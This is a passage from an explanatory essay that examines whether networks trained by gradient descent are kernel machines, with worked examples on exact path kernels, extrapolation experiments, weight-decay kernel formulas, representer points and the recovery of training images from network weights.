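Bell and colleagues first tested the formula on three classes of artificial points in 100 dimensions. Each class had 1,000 points scattered around its own centre with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres differed only in the first two dimensions. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU units, and every training step used all the data. Bell and colleagues report that with 100 integration points per step, the kernel machine matched the network to machine precision, the limit set by rounding in computer arithmetic. They plot the agreement for one class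 on 100 test points.

The second test used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, again with all the training data in every step. The kernel predictions matched the network's poorly with one integration point per step, which amounts to Domingos's sum, but closely with 200.

The calculation needs the weights from every training step. At each step, it also needs the gradient for every training example and the new input's gradient at up to 200 intermediate settings. For a network with 100,000 weights trained for 1,000 steps, the saved weights come to 100 million numbers. The gradients take up far more space. With 60,000 training images and ten outputs, they come to 60 billion numbers per step. Bell and colleagues therefore saved only the weights and recomputed the gradients as needed. They describe the method as tractable for small image classifiers, which is a much narrower claim than saying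 it is tractable for neural networks in general.

### What the match can show

The mathematics guarantees a close match. In each step, the weight change is the sum of the training gradients, each multiplied by its loss derivative and −ε. A program could therefore get the same prediction without the training data, by reading the weight changes from the saved files and multiplying them by the new input's averaged gradients. The same calculation would also recover the output of a network whose weights someone had moved at random, because the fundamental theorem of calculus applies to any path.

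Agreement therefore confirms that the code computes the gradients correctly and integrates them finely enough, but it is not evidence that networks work by comparing a new input with stored examples.

The failure with one integration point is more informative, because no theorem determines how large that error has to be. It shows that Domingos's sum can be badly wrong for a real image classifier trained with steps that worked well in practice. Bell and colleagues also compared gradient directions during training and concluded that practical steps do not follow gradient flow closely.

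### The same model, different credit

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel isn't unique, because the straight line between two weight settings is only one possible path. They note that changing the weights one at a time gives a kernel machine with the same outputs. The shares credited to individual examples can still differ between the two paths.

Consider a model with two weights, u and v, and an input with two parts, x₁ and x₂:

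f = ux₁ + vx₂ + uvx₁x₂

The weights u and v both start at 0. The model trains for one step of size 1 on example A at (1, 0) and example B at (0, 1), both with target 1. The loss is half the squared error. Example A raises u to 1 and example B raises v to 1, so the output for a new input at (1, 1) rises from 0 to 3.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit to A | Credit to B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
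| Both weights together | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| u first, then v | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| v first, then u | 2 | 1 | 3 |

There is only one training step here, so each row is an exact kernel machine with constant coefficients. The rows differ because the term uvx₁x₂ needs both weights, and it is attributed to whichever weight moves second. The optimizer made the whole move at once, so nothing in the training run favours one path over another. The straight line is a reasonable convention because it treats all the weights alike, but an exact total does not make the division among the examples a fact about the network.

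The ambiguity shrinks with the step size. If the same move took many small steps, the order of the weights within each step would make little difference to the credit.

### What the kernel values looked like

In the three-class problem, Bell and colleagues examined the kernel values between the training points and three new inputs, one at the centre of each class. Training points closer to an input in ordinary distance did not necessarily have higher values. Some points close to the boundaries between classes had slightly higher values than others in their class. Bell and colleagues suggest that late in training, when the network is already accurate, only the few examples it still gets wrong continue to affect the gradient. This is the effect of the factor 1 − p described earlier, which here also changes the kernel's measure of similarity.

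The kernel also behaved oddly far from the training data. Bell and colleagues used it in a Gaussian process, a kernel method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. In most directions, the predictions became more certain farther from the training points. With a Gaussian kernel, they become less certain, because similarity to the training points fades to zero. Bell and colleagues also refitted the coefficients with a support vector machine, and the resulting classifier was highly confident far from any training point too.

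Their interpretation conflicts with Domingos's view that networks do little representation learning. They write that most contributions to a prediction measure "an overall change in the network's internal representation". On this account, the network uses a broad pool of data to fit a transformation of the input space, and the remaining calculation is then trivial. They add that nearly all the information is in the kernel, as it must be when the coefficients are fixed in advance.

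The evidence for this is limited, consisting mainly of plots from one artificial problem, but it comes from researchers who set out to prove the kernel equivalence and who cite Domingos with approval. If they are right, a large kernel value means that an example helped shape the transformation. The example need not resemble the new input at all, as the stored-examples reading requires it to.

As further support, they observe that the length of a convolutional network's weight vector changed by only 20 to 30 per cent along the straight line from its initial weights to its trained weights, and they conclude that learning is mostly a change of angle. This may be true of the weights, but the kernel compares gradients, and the observation doesn't show how the angles of the gradients change.

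### Later versions

Bell's dissertation drops the strict definition of a kernel for practical work. Bell describes the applications of the original result as very limited, and presents a generalised formula without the tag, the constant bias term or the restriction on the loss. He says this formula is no longer strictly a kernel. It is the step-by-step formula derived above, which was already exact before the tag and the log-probabilities were added.

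Bell uses the exact path kernel to recognise inputs unlike the training data. If a new input's gradients are perpendicular to all the training gradients throughout training, every term in the sum is zero and the output stays at its initial value. The part of a gradient that lies within the span of the training gradients may therefore help to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Bell tried this on MNIST digits and pictures of clothing as a proof of concept, but did not compare it with leading methods.

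In *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks Beyond the Over-Parameterized Regime*, Shilton, Rana and colleagues (2024) list the exact path kernel among attempts to go beyond the tangent kernel, and argue that approximations and assumptions such as smoothness limit the use of this work. Their own theory describes exactly how one step of gradient descent changes a layered network, including networks with ReLU units. Its kernel is a matrix instead of a single number, and its formula includes higher-order terms in which training examples interact. The formula therefore lacks the feature that made kernel machines attractive, a plain sum of one similarity per example.

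Other researchers still use the term "kernel machine" loosely. Guo and colleagues apply it to their formulas for different optimizers, although those formulas contain "loss-dependent weights", which the strict definition does not allow.

The ExPLAIND method extends the exact path kernel to AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step. According to Paper Notes' *explaind unifying model data and training attribution to study model behavior*, the method also handles minibatches and changing learning rates, and divides each prediction among the training examples, the weights and the training steps.

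## Shape filling and parity: what the theorem implies about new inputs

Domingos's formula holds for every input, however little it resembles the training data. In their introduction, Courtois and colleagues take the theorem to imply that trained networks should fail on inputs that differ too much from their training data. Their reading relies on the premise that trained networks are approximately kernel machines, which predict well near their stored examples, but there is no reason to expect them to predict well far from those examples. Domingos explains brittleness with the same reasoning. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, he writes that a rapid loss of accuracy away from the training data is to be expected of "kernel estimators in high-dimensional spaces".

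### Kernels that fade with distance and kernels that don't

The argument works for the Gaussian kernel because only the bias term is left far from the stored examples. Statisticians often call such methods, which average the targets of nearby examples, "kernel estimators".

But a kernel doesn't have to fade with distance. The straight line w₁x + w₂ has the tangent kernel xx′ + 1. Suppose a kernel machine with this kernel stores two examples, 0 with target 1 and 1 with target 3, and gives them the coefficients −1 and 2. Its output is

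f(x) = −1 × 1 + 2 × (x + 1) = 2x + 1

At x = 1,000 it outputs 2,001, which is correct if the true rule is 2x + 1. The similarity between 1,000 and the stored example at 1 is 1,001, while that example's similarity to itself is only 2. A Gaussian kernel machine of width 1 with no bias term, fitted to the same two examples, outputs practically 0 at 1,000, so it fails to extrapolate even though both models are kernel machines in the strict sense.

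The theorem doesn't imply that the path kernel is local. Domingos notes that inputs that are far apart can be close in gradient space, and gives the maxima of a sine wave as an example. For the model a sin(wx) with positive a, the gradient with respect to a and w is (sin wx, ax cos wx), which equals (1, 0) at every maximum. The tangent kernel between any two maxima is therefore 1, however far apart they are. Domingos counts this as an advantage because it helps explain how path kernels can model complicated functions, but his explanation of brittleness, a few paragraphs earlier, depends on the kernel fading with distance.

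We can only tell whether a particular network's kernel is local by measuring it, because results from trained networks differ. When Courtois and colleagues trained a network to tell a circle from a disc, the 100 training points most similar to a given point by the normalised tangent kernel were roughly the 100 closest in ordinary distance. Guo and colleagues trained a network on a square wave, which jumps between −1 and 1, and found that inputs near a jump could be very close in ordinary distance but far apart in gradient space.

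### Filling in outlines

Courtois and colleagues tested extrapolation on a task with a known rule. The network receives an image of the outline of a connected shape and has to produce the filled shape. The problem comes from a dispute in the 1970s over whether perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, could recognise connectedness.

A short program can fill the shape by scanning each row from left to right and counting border pixels. A pixel is inside if the count so far is odd. For the row 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, the counts are 0 0 1 1 1 2 2, so the output is 0 0 1 1 1 0 0. (The rule assumes that each crossing is one pixel wide. A row that runs along a flat edge meets several border pixels in succession, and the count goes wrong, so real images need a slightly more careful program.)

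They trained a U-Net, a standard image-to-image network that here processes the picture at six scales, on 10,000 computer-generated shapes and tested it on 1,000 more. The score was the overlap, which is the area the predicted and true shapes share divided by the total area they cover. The U-Net reached 99.80 per cent. It also filled some tricky unseen shapes perfectly, including one that might confuse a person, but the overlap fell to 51 per cent on an even more convoluted shape.

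The failure shows that the network had not learned the general rule, since the rule works for any shape. High test accuracy could not have shown whether it had. The online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) points out that a model that only memorises can do well on new inputs from the same source. Its example is the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the closest stored input. With unlimited data and under some smoothness conditions, the method's expected error is at most twice the lowest achievable.

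It is much less clear that the failure has anything to do with kernels. Courtois and colleagues could not calculate the U-Net's tangent kernel because it required too much computation, so nobody knows whether the convoluted shape had low similarity to the training shapes. They say any network with enough layers can implement the scanning rule, but they don't show that this U-Net had enough. If it didn't, no training method could have made it succeed on every shape.

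### Running parity

To remove that second doubt, they turned to a one-dimensional version of the task for which they could write down a network that solves it. The input is a row of 128 zeros and ones, and the output at each position is the parity of the ones so far, which is 1 if their number is odd and 0 if it is even. They used 10,000 training samples, each with the same even number of ones. With ten ones there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs, so the training set contained roughly one in 20 billion of them.

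Their architecture rests on an identity for two bits u and v:

(u + v) mod 2 = max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

The right-hand side consists of two ReLU units, so a small network layer can compute the parity of a pair. Repeating the operation on the results gives the parity of four entries, then eight, and after seven rounds all 128. For the entries 1, 0, 1, 1, the pairs give 1 and 0, which combine to 1, the correct parity for three ones. The network gets the parity up to position k by applying the same procedure to the first k entries, padded with zeros. Two channels per layer are enough to represent the solution.

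Training did not find it so easily.

| Network | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tailored architecture, width below 8 | Never reached the solution, unless training started very close to it |
| Tailored architecture, width 8 or more | Reached the solution; error of 10⁻⁷ on inputs with 20 ones after training on inputs with 10 |
| One convolution made slightly larger | Never reached the solution at any width |
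| Many extra convolutions | After training on 10 ones, error of about 10⁻⁴ on 4 ones, 10⁻³ on 10 and 10⁻² on 20 |

The success in the second row is real extrapolation in terms of distance. An input with 20 ones differs from every training input in at least 10 places, and from a typical training input in about 27. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 would give it a similarity of at most 0.007 to any training input.

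The architecture helps explain this. At every level the network only has to combine two bits, so there are four cases: 00, 01, 10 and 11. All four occur often in 10,000 training inputs. A network that handles them correctly at each level gets every possible input right, even an unfamiliar one with 20 ones, because every input is made up of the same four cases.

The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with a local kernel. The network was trained on inputs with ten ones and never saw any with four, yet it did about ten times better on inputs with four ones than on new inputs with ten. Its error grew with the number of ones rather than with distance from the training data.

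### The same formula for success and failure

Courtois and colleagues take the parity experiments as further evidence that "a network only learns based on similarity", with no guarantee of perfect interpolation or extrapolation. They conclude that the results seem to confirm Domingos's interpretation that a network is little more than a sophisticated kernel machine that interpolates between known data.

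They are right that training is not guaranteed to find the correct rule. The parity networks could represent it, and training still missed it, even after heavy tuning. This is a good reason not to assume that a network with near-perfect test results has found the underlying rule.

Although the theorem doesn't guarantee correct outputs on new inputs, it doesn't predict failure either. In the formula, the output of the width-8 network is its untrained output plus a contribution from each training example, and the same is true of the networks that failed. Practical optimizers and ReLU units make the formula inexact or awkward to apply in both cases. If the U-Net had filled the convoluted shape correctly, the formula would have described that result too. Because the theorem holds whatever the outcome, it can't explain why one network extrapolated and another did not. The explanation has to come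 from the differences in width, the size of a convolution and the number of layers.

The optimizer also mattered. In a smaller task, the input had 64 positions with exactly two ones, or peaks, and the network had to decide whether the middle position lay between them. Courtois and colleagues trained the network on 1,024 samples by full-batch gradient descent, and it then classified all 2,016 possible inputs correctly. The training set covered up to about half of these inputs, so this was an easier test than doubling the number of ones. Still, looking up the closest training example would not have worked. Any two different inputs share either one peak or none, so only two distances are possible, and inputs at the same distance can have different answers.

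Here they could compute the tangent kernel. Inputs had the highest normalised similarity when they shared exactly one peak, but otherwise they found it very hard to tell from the similarities how the network separated the classes. A two-dimensional map of the gradients was more helpful. It showed three groups of inputs, one with both peaks to the left of the middle, one with both to the right, and one with a peak on each side.

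With more than two peaks, training with plain gradient descent no longer gave accurate results outside the training set, but switching to Adam fixed this. Domingos's theorem covers plain gradient descent most directly, but Adam's formula has largely the same kernel structure, so it would be odd to blame the failure on that structure.

### Unfamiliar digits and letters

A kernel-based explanation would be more convincing if similarity to the training data predicted where a network will fail. Guo and colleagues looked for this in demonstrations with MNIST handwritten digits.

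They first trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and drew a two-dimensional map of its gradients. Training separated these five digits into clear clusters, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. They present this as a geometric sign of extrapolation failure. But training did not require the network to tell a 5 from a 9, and a method that learned the rule for recognising 0 to 4 perfectly could also leave the unseen digits mixed together.

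For the next demonstration they trained on all ten handwritten digits and tested on printed ones, with ten images of each. They describe the performance as poor. The counts in Morel's slides are kinder:

| Printed digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The network classified 77 of the 100 printed digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10. Such networks usually do far better on handwritten digits, so accuracy fell, but most of what the network had learned carried over to printed digits, which it had never seen. Its mistakes are ones a person might understand, such as labeling four 6s as 5s and three 7s as 1s. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy was higher where the gradients of printed and handwritten digits were more alike. This finding is the most relevant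 to the kernel explanation, though it rests on ten images per digit.

Finally, they compared the digits with the letters M, N, U, V and A. The normalised tangent kernel between letters and digits was uniformly low after training. Low values like these could help flag inputs that don't belong, as Bell proposed with the exact path kernel. The comparison is weak evidence about extrapolation, because a classifier that can only output digits has no correct answer for an M.

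### Errors that training cannot correct

Guo and colleagues also have a theorem that links a network's remaining error to its kernel. Let Δ(x) be the target minus the trained network's output at x. The kernel operator turns this error into another function:

(KΔ)(x) = average over x′ of K(x, x′)Δ(x′)

K is the tangent kernel at the end of training, and the average weights each input by how often it occurs. The result is proportional to the rate at which further training would change the output at x. The null space of the operator contains the errors for which this rate is zero everywhere. According to the theorem, once training with squared error has settled, the remaining error is close to the null space with a probability that approaches 1 as the step size shrinks.

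For an example of such an error, suppose the model is wx, the inputs −1 and 1 are equally common, and the target is 1 for both. The two inputs' effects on w cancel at w = 0, so w settles there and the error is 1 at both inputs. The tangent kernel is xx′, and the average of xx′Δ(x′) over x′ is ½(x − x) = 0, so further training will not reduce the error.

The result is close to a restatement of its assumption. Because the tangent kernel is a dot product of gradients, KΔ(x) is the dot product of the gradient at x with the average of ∇f(x′)Δ(x′), and that average is the gradient of the total loss times −½. When training has settled, the gradient of the loss is zero, so KΔ is zero too. This holds whether the network has found the right rule or is stuck in a poor local minimum. The last step of the proof also has a gap, because it does not rule out a large error that lies in a direction to which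 the kernel gives very little weight. Such an error can make KΔ tiny without lying near the null space.

A bigger limitation for questions about new inputs is that the proof takes the loss over the whole distribution of inputs, as if the network had trained on all of them. It therefore describes errors that would remain even with unlimited data from that distribution. These differ from the U-Net's errors on a shape unlike those in its training set.

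Guo and colleagues come closer to that kind with a network of six ReLU units trained to fit 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98. Each unit outputs zero until x passes a threshold. In one run, all the thresholds started at 1. In another, one started at 2, just beyond the training data, so that unit output zero throughout training and its weights never changed. For inputs above 2, the unit adds a term that no training example has influenced. In Domingos's formula, this contribution is part of the bias term, the output of the untrained model. Test error stayed higher in this run than in the first.

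They detect such cases by a rank gap, meaning that the gradients at the test inputs point in directions that the gradients at the training inputs don't cover. Here the kernel view does identify a mechanism, and the rank gap is a useful warning sign, but it is not a reliable test of extrapolation. If the silent unit's output weight starts at 0, the gap is still there but the unit adds no error. A straight line fitted to x² at the inputs 0 and 1 has no rank gap anywhere, yet at x = 10 it gives 10 instead of 100.

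### Clock arithmetic with a kernel machine

We can also test the inference from kernel machines to failed extrapolation by checking whether a kernel machine can follow a rule on inputs unlike its stored examples. Modular addition is a good case. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 + 8 is 3. A model sees the answers for some of the 144 pairs of numbers and has to fill in the rest.

If the model receives each number as a separate symbol, the pairs most like (7, 8) are those that share one of its numbers, such as (7, 1) or (4, 8). None of these 22 pairs has the same answer, 3, because changing one number always changes the sum on the clock. A method that copies the nearest example is therefore always wrong on a new pair, as long as the training set contains at least one pair that shares a number with it.

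Now let the kernel compare the positions of the two sums on the clock face:

K((a, b), (a′, b′)) = cos(30° × (a + b − a′ − b′))

This is a valid kernel with two features, the cosine and sine of the angle of the sum. Two pairs have similarity 1 if their sums agree, 0.87 if the sums are an hour apart, and −1 if they are six hours apart. A kernel machine can store one example for each of the 12 answers and choose the answer whose example is most similar to the input. It then gets the other 132 pairs right, so it follows the rule perfectly even though it only compares inputs with stored examples.

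A person who knew the rule chose that kernel, so the example settles only the logical point and leaves open the practical question of whether a kernel machine can learn such a kernel from data. A kernel method can try to do so using the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which input directions most affect a model's output, averaged over the data. (These gradients are with respect to the input, whereas the tangent kernel's are with respect to the weights.) The method stretches its inputs along those directions, refits its coefficients and repeats.

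*Emergence in non-neural models: grokking modular arithmetic via average gradient outer product* (2024) applies this idea to the same kind of task. In grokking, a model fits its training examples early but starts getting new ones right only much later. Researchers first studied this in neural networks, where many took it as a sign that a network had moved from memorising to following a rule. If a non-neural model can make the same transition by learning its features, then calling a trained network a kernel machine does not settle whether it has found the rule.

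## What the final weights hold: linear regression, weight decay and recovered images

The stored-examples reading combines three claims: a trained model's output is a sum over its training examples, its weights still contain those examples, and the model compares each new input with them when it runs. Domingos's theorem supports only the first, and the other two don't follow from it. In linear regression, the sum is exact, but nobody can recover the examples from the weight, and the model makes no comparisons.

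### Three training sets, one weight

For the model f(x) = wx, trained from w = 0, the kernel form is literal, with constant coefficients and no bias term. Gradient flow on the sum of half the squared errors gives

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · (xᵢx), with aᵢ = −∫ L′ᵢ(t) dt

(The kernel here is xx′ itself, not its integral over time.) Very different training sets can lead to the same model.

| Training set | Final weight | Sum over examples |
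|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 · (1x) |
| (3, 6) | 2 | (2/3) · (3x) |
| (2, 4) and (−1, −2) | 2 | 0.8 · (2x) − 0.4 · (−1x) |
| None, weight set by hand | 2 | None |

In the third row, the gap 2 − w starts at 2 and shrinks as e⁻⁵ᵗ, so its integral over time is 0.4. The loss derivative is −2 times this gap on the first example and equal to the gap on the second, so the coefficients are 0.8 and −0.4.

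All four rows describe the same model, so inspecting the weight can't distinguish them. One could also write 2x as (2/5) · (5x) and credit an example at 5 that never existed. The sum therefore depends on the training history and can't be determined from the final weight alone. The model multiplies its input by 2 whether the 2 came from one example, two or none.

Recovering the examples requires outside information. Someone who knows that training used a single example, with target 6, can solve 2x₁ = 6 and get x₁ = 3. Without that knowledge, they can tell from the weight only that the target was twice the input. A linear model with d inputs has d weights, which are too few to determine a hundred examples of d numbers each.

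### Origin and superposition

A defender can reply that the claim is about where a model's weights came from. The theorem covers models trained by gradient descent, so a weight set by hand is no counterexample, and for a trained model the sum correctly describes how each example contributed. This is a good defence of the sum, and it is the idea behind data attribution. But a defender who uses it gives up the claim that the finished model memorizes its data, because a weight can come entirely from examples and retain almost no information about them.

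Domingos's own reply is that the weights hold the examples in superposition. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, he describes the examples as "effectively all stored and matched simultaneously" and notes that superposition is also essential to efficient radio communication.

A radio receiver can separate two stations because each broadcasts on its own frequency. In the third row of the table, the examples contribute 1.6 and 0.4 to the weight, but these contributions cannot be recovered from their total of 2 alone. "Matched simultaneously" can therefore only mean that the output equals what separate matching would have given, which repeats the claim about the sum. A large network has far more weights than this model, so it might preserve enough information to separate its examples.

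### A kernel form that needs only the final weights

The sums so far depend on the whole training run. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, leads to a much stronger result. It adds (λ/2)|w|² to the total loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero:

Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) + λw = 0

Rearranging gives the weights as a sum over the examples, with every quantity taken at the end of training:

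w = −(1/λ) Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

To turn this into a formula for the output, the model must be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by cᵏ for some fixed degree k. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization* (2020) gives the example of a fully connected ReLU network, whose degree equals its number of layers. Differentiating f(x; cw) = cᵏf(x; w) with respect to c and then setting c to 1 gives Euler's identity:

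w · ∇f(x) = k f(x)

Substituting the sum for w gives

f(x) = −(1/(λk)) Σᵢ L′ᵢ K_w(x, xᵢ)

where K_w is the tangent kernel at the final weights.

The model f = uvx, with weights u and v, has degree 2 in its weights. It is trained on the example (1, 2) with half the squared error and λ = 0.5. Apart from u = v = 0, the stationary points have u = v and uv = 1.5, so the output at 1 is 1.5 and the loss derivative is −0.5. The gradient at x is (vx, ux), so the kernel between x and the example is (u² + v²)x = 3x. The kernel's coefficient is 0.5/(0.5 × 2) = 0.5, and their product is 0.5 × 3x = 1.5x, which equals the trained model.

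For squared error, the coefficients also satisfy a familiar equation. Each one is the example's remaining error, yᵢ − f(xᵢ), divided by λk. Solving for all of them together gives

a = (K + kλI)⁻¹ y

which is kernel ridge regression with penalty kλ. In the example, this is 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A homogeneous network that has settled under weight decay is thus already the kernel ridge regression of its own final tangent kernel, with no refitting. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, obtain this endpoint in a theory of wide networks that do learn features, so the result does not depend on the lazy regime.

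The coefficients depend on the training errors, which weight decay keeps from reaching zero. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, calculate these errors for a fixed kernel. If the kernel has strength Λ in some direction, a fraction kλ/(Λ + kλ) of the target remains unfitted in that direction. In the example, this is 1/4 of the target of 2, which gives the error of 0.5. They argue that in grokking these remaining errors keep reshaping the kernel long after the network has fitted its training labels, so the kernel in the formula may form very late in training.

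### Which objections remain

The formula meets the strict definition of a kernel machine. Its kernel is a proper dot product, its coefficients are the same for every input, and it has no bias term. Domingos absorbed the regularizer into the bias term, but here the regularizer removes the influence of the untrained model. The formula also doesn't depend on the training path, so it still holds with large steps, minibatches and momentum if the weights end at a stationary point. This condition excludes AdamW, which applies weight decay outside the rescaled gradient step and so converges, if at all, to a different point.

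The timing objection still stands, because the kernel is known only once training is over. The formula also applies to fewer models than Domingos's theorem. Pracher and colleagues note that bias terms, normalization layers and standard attention generally break homogeneity, as do residual paths that mix different degrees. The formula therefore doesn't cover the usual form of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In networks that aren't homogeneous, the final weights are still a sum over the examples' gradients, but the kernel sum gives w · ∇f(x), which is no longer a multiple of the output. For example, the model uvx + b gives 2uvx + b.

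When the penalty is small, a small error in the model's output can greatly change the formula's coefficients. In the uvx example, the loss derivative at the stationary point is always −λ. With λ = 0.001, stopping training when the output at the training input is off by 0.001 could change the coefficient from 0.5 to 0 or 1.

The final weights still don't determine the sum. Training the same model on the single example (3, 14/3) has the same stationary point, uv = 1.5. The loss derivative there is −1/6, so the sum is (1/6) · (9x) instead of 0.5 · (3x). The formula even holds at u = v = 0, where the model has learned nothing, because the kernel is zero there. The trained model still computes its output by multiplying u, v and x.

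### Representer points

The argument also works for a network that is homogeneous in only some of its weights. If the last layer is linear, the output has degree 1 in that layer's weights. Applying the argument to those weights gives a sum in which the kernel is the dot product of two inputs' last hidden layers. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for any stationary point with weight decay on the last layer. They call each training example's contribution its representer value, which raises the score of a class if positive and lowers it if negative. For an image of an antelope that a network had labelled as a deer, the training images with the most negative values included many that showed an antelope with another animal and were labelled as the other animal.

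The last-layer formula and the full formula can both be exact for the same network yet give different credit. For example, suppose the one-hidden-unit model f = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂) is trained on A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), both with target 2. If λ is about 0.707, training can settle at u₁ = u₂ ≈ 1.03 and v ≈ 1.46, with an output of 1.5 at each example. The two formulas then divide the credit for the output at A as follows.

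| Weights in the formula | Credit to A | Credit to B | Output at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer (v) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| All weights | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.5 |

The hidden unit has the same output for A and B, so the last-layer formula gives them equal credit. The full formula also includes the gradients of u₁ and u₂, which differ between A and B. Both formulas use the same final weights, so smaller training steps cannot remove this disagreement, though they can remove the ambiguity of the exact path kernel.

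Two surveys describe related limits of representer points. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that they depend only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions, a rival method, use the whole model. Representer points may therefore give little credit to a training example that shaped the earlier layers. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) adds that the theorem behind representer points requires regularization.

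Many existing networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, so Yeh and colleagues fit a last layer with weight decay to the network's own outputs. This took less than a minute for VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and the correlation between the old and new outputs was almost 1. But most of the outputs lay near the two ends of the scale, so the correlation could be high even if the two models ranked the examples within each cluster differently. To test the method on mislabelled data, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels in a set of car and horse images, then checked the images in order of coefficient size. This found as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and correcting them gave the highest test accuracy of the methods compared.

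Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, used a stricter test of agreement. They took a normalised form of the tangent kernel from trained networks, fitted new coefficients, and checked whether the kernel machine and the network ranked inputs in the same order by confidence in the correct class. The rank correlation was at least 0.7 in every experiment, including one in which the language model BERT judged whether sentences were grammatical. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.7 means the two models agree on the order of 85 per cent of pairs. That makes the kernel machine a useful approximation, but disagreement on up to 15 per cent of pairs is a lot for a method meant to explain individual answers.

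### Classifiers without weight decay

Classifiers can reach a similar formula without any penalty. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved the underlying theorem, which Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) restate in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. It concerns a homogeneous ReLU network that gradient flow trains with the logistic loss on two classes, with labels yᵢ of 1 or −1. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is on the correct side, it falls towards zero and the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles. After rescaling, the limiting weights satisfy the first-order conditions of a maximum-margin problem, which asks for the smallest weights that give yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. One of these conditions is

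w = Σᵢ μᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

The multipliers μᵢ are never negative, and they are zero for every example whose output exceeds the margin. Euler's identity then gives

f(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ μᵢ yᵢ K_w(x, xᵢ)

This closely resembles a support vector machine, which also relies only on the examples nearest the boundary. For the linear model wx with positive examples at 1 and 3, the solution is w = 1. Only the example at 1 is on the margin, and moving the other from 3 to 5 or 50 would not change the weight. Even in this ideal limit, many of the training examples can have no effect on the weights.

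### Recovering training images

Given a network's weights and architecture, Haim and colleagues searched for images and multipliers that satisfy the equation. They started with random images, at least twice as many as in the training set, and assigned half to each class. They then adjusted the pixels and multipliers to reduce the difference between the network's weights and Σᵢ μᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ), penalizing negative multipliers and pixels outside the valid range.

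There is some reason to expect this to work, because the equation must hold for every weight separately, so each weight gives one equation. The main network has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which gives about 4 million weights for CIFAR-10 images. That is more than the roughly 3.1 million unknowns in a thousand candidate images of 3,072 numbers each. The linear model had only one weight, however many examples there were.

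In a small test, the method recovered all 20 training points on a circle, with some noise, without prior knowledge of the data. Haim and colleagues then trained one network to separate animals from vehicles on 500 CIFAR-10 images and another to separate odd from even digits on 500 MNIST images. They show 45 reconstructions from each, many slightly noisy but clearly recognisable as training images. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of examples on the margin.

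These networks were trained unusually, using all the data at every step for a million epochs, with very small starting weights in the first layer. Reconstructions were worse with standard starting weights, and recovery became harder as the training set grew. But some departures from the theory did little damage, and the method also worked with bias terms in every hidden layer, with minibatches of 50, and after 10,000 epochs.

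Haim and colleagues found the successes by comparing the candidates with the real training images. For the 500-image networks, 100 runs of the search produced 100,000 candidates, some of which were noise. An attacker without the training set would need another way to identify the real images.

The result is still strong evidence that weights can contain individual examples. When the researchers displayed the first layer's weights as pictures, no more than three or four resembled a training image. But the researchers recovered dozens of training images from all the weights together, so Domingos's idea of superposition describes these networks much better than it describes the linear model.

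Recovering images from the weights is not evidence that the network compares new inputs with those images. The weights contain the information, but extracting it requires a separate search, and each run took 100,000 optimization steps, or about half an hour on a graphics processor. The network does no such search when it classifies an image, which takes one pass through three layers.

### How far recovery scales

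In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues extended the method to more classes and, with the weight-decay equation, to other losses. Their printed equation omits the minus sign, but the multipliers can absorb it. They count a reconstruction as good if it scores at least 0.4 on SSIM, a measure of image similarity. With 500 training images, they obtained 101 good reconstructions from a ten-class network and 40 from a two-class one. Networks with more classes have more examples near a boundary, which may explain the difference. However, the ten-class network classified only 32 per cent of new images correctly, which is poor by ordinary standards.

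Weight decay often made recovery easier. It removed the need for tiny starting weights and allowed reconstructions from a small convolutional network, where the original method had failed. For regression losses, examples with larger remaining errors were easier to recover. This may be because, in the formula, each example's gradient enters the weights in proportion to its loss derivative.

A smaller share of the images could be recovered from larger training sets. In tests on two-class data, all 10 images in the smallest training set could be recovered from wide enough networks. With 500 images, at most 8 per cent could be recovered, even from the widest networks. Buzaglo and colleagues still recovered some images, at lower quality, from a network 10,000 units wide that they had trained on 5,000 images. They did not test networks with residual connections or training with augmented data,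 both of which are common in practice.

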